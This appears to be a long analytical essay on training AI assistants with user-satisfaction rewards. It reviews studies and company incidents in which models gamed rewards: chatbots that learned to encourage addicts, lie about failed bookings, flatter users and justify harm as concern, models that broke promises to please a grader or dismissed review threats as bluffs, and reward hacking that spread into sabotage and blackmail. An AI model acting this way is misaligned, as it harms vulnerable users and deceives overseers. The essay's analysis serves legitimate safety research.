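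Questionnaire results also depend on who answers. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a click, so less than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of an assistant's users are satisfied, but only 1% of them answer compared with 3% of dissatisfied users, the survey result will be 57% satisfied. The assistant could raise this figure to 80% by getting both groups to answer at the same rate, without making anyone more satisfied.

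### Where ratings follow real benefit

The corrected version of the 2024 experiment is some of the best evidence that training on people's preferences can lead to real improvement. Nobody had trained the reward model specifically to recognise correct answers about stories, yet training against it made the answers much more accurate. The past preferences of Chatbot Arena users must therefore have contained information about accuracy that training could use.

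The programming students' verdicts also correlated at 0.49 with whether a program passed its full set of tests, not far below the 0.63 correlation between one student's verdicts and another's. Shoppers in the study of hindsight ratings lowered their ratings of the dishonest assistant as soon as they learned what they had bought.

All these cases had something to check the answer against, such as a passage, a test or a product's features. Ratings should therefore be most reliable for tasks like fixing a program the user can run, finding a fact in a document they have open, or ordering something that soon arrives. They should also work fairly well for jokes and music, where the benefit is the enjoyment itself, but much less well for medical, financial or personal advice, where the user never sees what would have happened otherwise. Research summaries fall in between, because users could check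 them but mostly don't.

Even for checkable tasks, ratings that track correctness before training may not track it afterwards. The students judged the original model's programs fairly well and the trained model's much worse, because training had favoured the errors they missed. A company that validates its ratings once and then trains on them for a year is relying on a check of the model as it was before that training.

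### What would settle the question

None of these studies compared real users' ratings with what the assistant had actually done and how things turned out for those same users. A decisive study would train several versions of one model on real users' immediate ratings, optimizing each more strongly than the last. It would then randomly assign people to use the original model or one of these versions for several months, on tasks from both ends of the range, such as repairing code, booking travel, learning a subject and dealing with a conflict at work.

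For each request, researchers would record the user's rating, what the user believed the assistant had done, and what it had done according to the logs. They would later measure the outcome using a source the assistant couldn't influence, such as an exam set by someone else, the airline's records, or a colleague's account of how the conflict ended. They would also pay a random sample of users to answer, so that the results didn't depend on who chose to respond. Comparing beliefs with logs would reveal mistaken users, and comparing ratings with later outcomes would reveal harmful advice. Comparing the paid answers with ordinary clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would show how inaccurately that feedback measures satisfaction.

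The study would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in benefit of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level. If measured benefit kept rising with the ratings as training went further, even for personal advice, supporters of user-set reward would be right that satisfaction tracks benefit, which their case depends on. If benefit rose at first and then fell while ratings kept rising, the turning point for each kind of task would mark how far developers can safely train on satisfaction.

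## What language models learn from feedback that can be gamed

Repeatedly training a chatbot on real people's ratings is expensive, and it could be unethical when some of those people are deciding whether to start drinking again, so Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users. Simulated users can show what a chatbot learns when some of its users are gameable, but not how many real people are.

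### Training on simulated thumbs

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. When asked directly for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, this copy was bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as real users do, so Williams and colleagues instead treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

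They then applied Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. Unlike direct preference optimisation, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the feedback that companies can collect for free. The updated chatbot talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. The conversations started from about 128,000 openings in four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments such as flight bookings or gambling.

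| Setting | Sub-environments | Why ratings and real help differ | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | 4 | The booking fails, and the user can't see this | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | 8 | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, but will enjoy it at first | To leave out the risks, making the user more likely to try it |
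| Political questions | 4 | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the chatbot mostly behaved well, though it gave some bad advice and tended to agree with people about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. KTO doesn't search for new strategies, so the chatbot had to produce slightly more agreeable replies by chance before training could reinforce them. When a simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, considered taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more tickets, the trained chatbot called the plan clever.

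Action advice comes closest of the four to testing the influence incentive. The user could act on the chatbot's first message before the conversation continued, and the simulation assumed that acting would go well and improve later ratings. Training scored the conversation as a whole, so the first message got credit for those ratings, and the chatbot learned to push users towards the harmful action. This shows influence over only two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce much more harm than in the short ones. It is still unknown whether the same kind of training could teach a chatbot to change someone's tastes over weeks.

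The chatbot's new behaviour sometimes spread to other settings. After training on action advice alone, it also lied consistently about failed bookings. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest (27 billion parameters), although Williams and colleagues spent less effort tuning the training for these models.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

In the runs described so far, every user was gameable. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then added users who rated sound advice highly. The chatbot saw notes from earlier conversations, which described gameable users as easily persuaded and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with everyone else.

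To see why being rare doesn't protect this group, let *g* be the share of users who are gameable. The chatbot's average reward is

*g* × (average reward from gameable users) + (1 − *g*) × (average reward from other users).

If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can change how it treats one without changing how it treats the other. The replies that get the highest reward from gameable users are therefore the same whether *g* is 50% or 0.01%. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because the formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately and doesn't contain *g*.

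A small *g* slows learning because the chatbot meets gameable users less often, but selecting extreme ratings can make up for some of the delay. In a mixed pool of 160 conversations, about three would involve the 2% of users who are gameable. If those three got the highest ratings, they would be three of the ten conversations that training treats as having a thumbs-up.

Rarity does protect people whom the chatbot can't identify. Suppose a harmful reply raises the reward by 0.7 with a gameable user and lowers it by 0.7 with anyone else. Giving that reply to everyone would change the average reward by

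0.02 × 0.7 − 0.98 × 0.7 = −0.67,

so training would discourage it. With an imperfect clue, the harmful reply pays only if the clue makes the user more likely than not to be gameable. At 2%, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others (0.98 ÷ 0.02). If 60% of gameable users pleaded for permission but only 1% of others did, a plea would be enough.

Williams and colleagues tested several clues to which users were gameable, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. When the only difference was whether users liked red or blue, the chatbot learned to target those who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes described users as gullible, perhaps because that description made it more careful. When both groups opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75%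 of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. If only 2% of users were gameable, clues that weak would probably not make harmful replies worthwhile under the invented rewards above. An assistant that remembers months of conversations would have much better clues.

### Harm that looks like concern

Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, though it hadn't been trained to do so. They gave it notes on two versions of a simulated user, a man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and wondered whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. When the notes described him as heavily dependent on the chatbot, its written reasoning was that he needed the drug to keep his job, and it told him to take it. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, its reasoning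 covered the dangers of relapse, and it offered to help him find another way to cope. The same model answered no when asked whether recommending drugs was ever excusable.

In its written reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes while also planning to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The reasoning may not show how the model chose its replies, particularly because its instructions pushed it to keep justifying its goals. Still, it suggests that a monitor checking for mentions of ratings would miss most of the harm, because the reasoning usually expresses concern for the user.

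Three standard benchmarks, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language, also often failed to detect the problem, showing no change after training even when every user had been gameable. In the therapy setting with 2% gameable users, the trained model scored no differently from the original. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. A chatbot could pass this test and still encourage a lonely gambler, because the quiz contains nothing like the clues it has learned to respond to. Developers can look for the problem in conversations like those used for training, but outsiders generally can't access those conversations.

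### Two remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples from public datasets meant to teach safe behaviour to the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm. They did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the rejected replies as negative examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

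The judge for the booking assistant was shown when a booking had failed and was instructed to treat hiding the error as deceptive. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This tactic is harder to recognise as dishonest, since a helpful travel agent might ask the same question.

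The earlier formula for training with a KL penalty shows how removing one trick can make another more common. Suppose that before training, 98% of the assistant's replies are honest reports, 1% are false confirmations and 1% are attempts to talk the user out of the trip, with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. After training at β = 0.1, false confirmations rise to 88% of replies and attempts at dissuasion to only 4%. If a filter eliminates false confirmations, dissuasion rises to 36%. A judge therefore has to catch every harmful reply that earns more than an honest one, including tricks the assistant rarely used before.

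In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge was good at removing openly harmful replies, and the chatbot was trained only on borderline ones that passed the filter. It still learned to give harmful replies consistently. Each borderline reply may have been acceptable on its own, but training on many of them rewarded the chatbot for telling users what they wanted to hear.

### Whether larger models are safer

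Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested whether better models would resist this pressure, using 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They used versions of three of the same settings, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. Their training method compared several answers to the same prompt and strengthened those that scored better than the rest.

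Model size correlated with how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users. In therapy talk, this difference was smaller for larger models (correlation −0.84), but it was greater for them in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and greater harm. Larger models were safer than smaller ones, as in therapy talk, only when the notes also described vulnerable users and the two groups no longer differed in writing style. The larger models seem to have been better at responding to explicit warnings, but also at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for validation.

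Size alone didn't prevent harm, since two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training were about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots. Safety training probably helped by making harmful replies so rare that the method had few to reinforce. KTO may have offered less protection because it selected the highest-rated replies from a large pool, which could include rare ones.

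Harm was also hard to predict. Of seven safety benchmarks, only a sycophancy test strongly predicted later harm, and only in action advice. The models' behavior before training helped little in predicting it. In therapy talk, three Qwen models treated gameable and other users alike before training, but after training the 4-billion-parameter model exploited gameable users more than the smaller ones did.

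### How far to trust simulated users

These experiments build gameable users into the simulation, so they can't be evidence that such users exist. In therapy talk and action advice, for example, gameable users are written to want an excuse. The booking system always fails, and users who follow harmful advice have a good experience, at least at first. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as a few real users sometimes reward harmful replies.

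An experiment by Sabour and colleagues, cited in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), shows that people can approve of an adviser who is steering them wrong, as the evaluators did when they accepted more wrong answers after training. The researchers gave advisers based on GPT-4o a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. Because the researchers supplied the objective, the experiment doesn't show that training on ratings would produce one.

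Another study cited there, with 10,101 participants, found that models that manipulate more readily aren't reliably more effective at it. A chatbot that often manipulates simulated users might therefore have little effect on real ones. In most of the settings Williams and colleagues used, the chatbot and the simulated users were also copies of the same Llama model, so the chatbot may partly have learned which responses Llama rates highly.

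Eshuijs and colleagues checked some of these measurements. Three people rated 150 replies, and their judgements of harm agreed with the evaluating model's almost as well as with one another's. The ratings used to train the chatbots were less well supported, because a second language model often disagreed with them. Chatbots could also earn high ratings without harmful behaviour. Asking the user a question raised the reward in both advice settings, and in therapy talk the larger models earned high rewards with replies that were much less harmful. A real company's results would therefore depend on which pleasing replies its chatbot tried and how many users were gameable.

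### From pleasing people to tampering

A chatbot can learn all of this without aiming for high ratings, but a model rewarded for flattery might later pursue the reward itself.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on tasks that were easy to game, then gave them a chance to tamper with their own reward, which they had never been trained to do. Some did, and standard safety training failed to prevent it. But as Williams and colleagues point out, the sequence of training tasks was carefully designed, and tampering was very rare. The result doesn't clearly show whether the models had learned to want reward in general or had learned several ways of cheating and treated tampering as another.

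In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied *reward hacking*, exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, in programming tasks of the kind used to train real products. Models that learned to cheat on the tests also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research, and they sometimes pretended to share their developers' aims.

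Anthropic has released limited details of its models and training, so an open replication is valuable. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, and hinted at ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. They then put the model in fictional scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system for monitoring it. Misbehaviour increased as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Training on a version of the problems without the loopholes reduced misbehaviour. These controls suggest that the cheating caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

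How far the misbehavior spread depended on how the training prompt described the cheating. When the prompt said cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, although another replication, by Golechha and others, found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also gave the model this message before the reinforcement learning, through about 56,000 invented documents. The model then approved of cheating when asked, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than models that hadn't seen the documents.

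In another test, documents linked cheating with particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat came to express those opinions. Neither blackmail nor the new opinions had earned any reward in training, so a general desire for reward is a poor explanation for why they appeared. More likely, learning to cheat strengthened whatever the model already associated with cheating.

Such spreading isn't inevitable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the study's main test after learning from examples of reward hacking, though it showed some other undesirable behaviour. None of these experiments used satisfaction as the reward. Learning to flatter might affect a model's other behaviour less than learning to cheat on a test, because the model may associate flattery with politeness as well as dishonesty.

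### Testing whether a model follows the reward

As long as a grader rewards what the user wants, a model that aims to please the grader behaves like one that aims to help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* separates the two by changing what the model believes. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set swapped these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, never how an AI behaved.

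The conflict matters because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The test measures how far the model's behaviour shifts towards the grader's preference:

shift = logit(rate when the grader favours the behaviour) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it),

where logit(*p*) = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A shift of zero means that the grader and the other party have equal influence, and a positive shift means that the grader has more.

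In one version of the test, which concerned honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late stage in the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Shift |
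|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify records, gave a similar result. On choices of coding style, the grader's influence relative to that of users and leadership also grew during training. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less. The later model had therefore probably not just become more responsive to anything it read in the documents.

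Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models seem to have picked up a broader tendency to follow the grader.

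The method correctly identified models trained to please a grader or OpenAI's leadership, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues think the training to please users worked poorly on this model. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks.

### What models write about reward

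OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during the same o3 run, the model also wrote more in its reasoning about how it might be graded or monitored. In one test, such reasoning became more common although the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model noted that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

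*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test, in which the user asks for one kind of number while a note in the prompt hints that another kind will earn a reward. The model followed the hint more often as training went on. It didn't do so when the note described the number as a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just following any hint it saw. The model from late in training sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. In some cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

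Safety training reduced this behaviour in some tests. When the model had a chance to falsify records, reasoning about grading fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its reasons. In an impossible programming task, reasoning about grading barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies that OpenAI sampled.

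Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5 in which suppressing the model's internal representation of its grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

### Which predictions the results favour

The experiments with simulated users suggest that reward forms habits, including habits of influencing people. The chatbots learned from replies they had already given, and responded to clues as arbitrary as a favourite colour. The two-turn conversations also support the prediction that an agent will influence its user when training rewards it for the user's later ratings. The results in these settings give little support to the hope that user feedback will make an agent helpful, although safe replies sometimes earned high ratings too.

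The tests on o3 are harder to explain by fixed habits. The late model changed its behaviour to suit a new belief about the grader, even when this meant breaking a promise and going against its developers' wishes. In the table of rival predictions, this is closest to the prediction for an agent that looks for the reward after the reward has moved. It is still not the result that Alex Turner said would prove him wrong, because the model broke its promise to finish the task rather than to get reward without doing the task.

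Commenters on the toy test disagreed about whether the model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. One argued that a model with hidden long-term plans would be foolish to reveal itself for such a small reward. The post's author replied that the model might correctly expect no serious consequences.

o3's training also differs from a user-satisfaction reward in that the grader and the user were separate parties with conflicting wishes. When users set the reward, the grader is the user, so a test would need to separate what people rate highly from what they want. Researchers could train two copies of an assistant on documents that agree that users want to hear about failed bookings. One set would say that users give honest reports a thumbs-up, and the other that they give them a thumbs-down. An assistant that had learned to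 help would report the failure in both cases.

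## What happened when companies trained on real users' reactions

Several companies have trained products on real users' reactions. Most combined those reactions with other rewards, tested each version before release or monitored the product for problems. Their results are the best available evidence on whether such safeguards work when user satisfaction is used as a reward.

A second reward can restrain the first only if it registers the fault. In the flight booking example, users rate a false confirmation 0.7 higher than an honest report. Suppose developers give users' ratings a weight of *w* and annotators' judgements a weight of 1 − *w*, and annotators score the false confirmation lower by *d*. The false confirmation still gets the higher total when

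0.7*w* > (1 − *w*) × *d*, or *w* > *d* ÷ (0.7 + *d*).

If annotators can check the airline's records, *d* is 1 and an honest reply earns more reward than a false confirmation as long as users' ratings have less than about 59% of the weight. If annotators only find the confirmation slightly suspicious, *d* is 0.1 and the limit falls to 12.5%. If they can't tell that the booking failed, *d* is 0 and the false confirmation earns more at any weight.

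### Mixing hearts with other rewards

Meta tried this kind of mixture when it trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions. Han and colleagues call the method *reinforcement learning from user feedback* (RLUF). Their reward model, P[Love], predicts these reactions.

They checked P[Love]'s predictions before using it to train a chatbot. They averaged its scores for each of ten earlier models on the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between those averages and how often each model got hearts in live use. However, none of those models had been trained to earn hearts, so the check couldn't show whether the scores would stay reliable for a chatbot that had been.

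Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgements. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
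| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%. The interval was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user can leave many hearts.

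The helpfulness scores have no natural zero, so a fall from 1.53 to 1.28 is hard to interpret as a percentage. The function σ from direct preference optimisation gives a rough idea of its size. If every answer's score had fallen by 0.25, the helpfulness model's scores would imply that annotators prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. The same calculation gives about 52% for the version with a weight of 0.1.

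Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed at 0.7, because adding the heart reward increased the total weight. Helpfulness made up 70% of the total in the original version but only 54% in the version with the largest heart reward. Each reward model also scored replies to its own set of prompts, so a reply could score highly on P[Love] without having to satisfy the helpfulness model. Han and colleagues suggest that future versions give the heart reward only to replies that also score well for helpfulness.

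People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. As a result, the chatbot with the largest heart reward learned to use phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" even when the user wasn't leaving. It repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

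These farewells were the most visible fault, but they can explain little of the rise in hearts. Per million messages, the most heavily trained version produced about 20,800 more replies containing "bye" than the original. If each of these replies was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer, more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

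A developer who removed the farewells would therefore keep most of the extra hearts, but it is unclear how much users would benefit. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone. It also tended to give justified refusals low scores. Filtering its training data did little to correct this, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

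P[Love] continued to predict hearts reasonably well. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, both within the margins of error of the live results. The main problem was that a reply could become more likely to get a heart while becoming less helpful, and predicting hearts more accurately would not fix this.

### Limiting how far each version moves

Makers of companion chatbots had used their customers' reactions earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at the chatbot company Chai trained a reward model on signals from users' conversations. Their chatbot generated several replies and used the reward model to reject low-scoring ones, much as in best-of-*n* sampling. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. Chai counted longer conversations as a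 success, although Meta's chatbot had learned to end conversations when it was rewarded for hearts.

Meta later described a longer effort with similar aims in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 generations of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured by *breadth* (how regularly people used the characters) and *depth* (how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all).

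The main reward came from annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a new message within ten minutes, and tried using these predictions as additional rewards. After each release, they collected new conversations, retrained the reward models and repeated the process.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long tests. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%, even though the reward model had given it unusually high scores. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but on conversations from internal testers it did so only 43.7% of the time.

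Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to give kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They decided to keep this win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two groups of conversations as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

It is less clear whether users' reactions caused the failure. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as one reason for not optimising such reactions directly, which implies that the reactions contributed. But they don't report how much weight the reactions had in version 12's reward, and annotators supplied the main component. Version 12 is therefore better evidence about the danger of optimising any learned reward too hard than about user feedback in particular.

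A ceiling on each version's win rate also doesn't limit the total change across versions. A win rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. If a single reward model scored eight successive versions, each with that win rate over the one before, and the odds multiplied, the last version would beat the starting one about 96% of the time (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 to 1). Fresh data makes this less dangerous, because a new reward model may not share the old one's mistakes. Fresh data also seems to be necessary, since Meta's reward models matched later batches of annotators' judgements from live chats only 50–55% of the time, close to chance. The match rate rose to 61–67% for batches included in training.

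Nie and colleagues give four reasons for not using predicted user reactions as direct rewards:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. A reward based on thumbs therefore favours long answers over useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Training can then reinforce the flattery.
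- Reactions are more common in some activities than others. A reward model can predict them by recognising a romantic role-play or a request for an image, without judging the reply.
- A user's mood may depend on earlier messages, so the latest reply can get credit or blame that it doesn't deserve.

They instead used the predicted chance of a thumbs-up or a continued conversation to help select good replies for the chatbot to imitate. Users still influence the training, but the chatbot isn't trained to maximize the prediction.

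Correcting the reward model didn't remove every unwanted habit. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the chatbot's replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the chatbot imitating the style of earlier messages in each conversation, so they began cleaning up those messages as well as the reward.

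All these safeguards can show that people really use a new version more, but not whether those people are better off.

### Testing a version before release

Developers can also test a model on a small group of users to look for problems before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and released it anyway.

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It hasn't disclosed what that signal was or how much weight the ratings had. Meta's experiment illustrates how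 the primary signal could weaken without anyone reducing its weight.

Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose to rely on the favourable user data.

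Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation in *The New York Times*. They report that OpenAI chose the update, known internally as HH, over several other candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

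The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The user test had a basic weakness as a safeguard. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on the ratings, and flattery could plausibly improve the other two measures. The test could therefore show that people liked the update without showing that they liked it partly for a bad reason. The expert testers judged something else, and their doubts turned out to be more informative.

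OpenAI's "early assessment", published a week after the release, was that the thumbs reward and the other changes may each have contributed to the problem. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes made the effects worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs reward.

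There is also some evidence that the new reward wasn't the whole explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI added the thumbs reward in the April update, so that reward can't explain the earlier flattery. User ratings could still have contributed in another form, since OpenAI's shorter post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company ordinarily uses them to shape its models.

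The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. It describes people who kept using it for hours a day throughout the spring and summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. These cases show how serious the stakes are, but not how much any particular reward contributed to the crises.

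In the shorter post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This might discourage flattery that soon becomes annoying. But if training gave the model credit for satisfaction weeks later, it would also strengthen the incentive to influence users.

Return visits are also a doubtful measure of long-term benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, but even then, frequent use isn't a reliable sign that a chatbot is helping.

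In a later post, OpenAI promised a more direct remedy. It would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems like deception or personality, even when user tests looked good. By October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Goals like this put pressure on companies to weaken safeguards that make their products less popular.

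### Correcting the reward after release

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models much more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

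0.75*p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore receives the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Under this simple rule, an obvious one-word completion could receive more reward on average than a useful block of code that is less likely to be accepted. Cursor's actual reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

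The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor equally often, they accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, users who had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75. The main benefit was fewer interruptions, which helps people concentrate.

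Acceptance is a cleaner signal than a heart because the user has to respond to the suggestion to use it. Developers still have to decide how to count suggestions that get no response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, so it counts a good suggestion as rejected when the programmer takes longer than that to consider it.

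Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which they collect users' responses, turn them into rewards, update the model, test it and release it again. Composer comes much closer to learning while in use than a chatbot retrained every few months does, although each update still draws on many users at once and doesn't experiment on one person.

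In a live test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Both measures seem close to the user responses that Cursor trains on, so they aren't an independent check on code quality.

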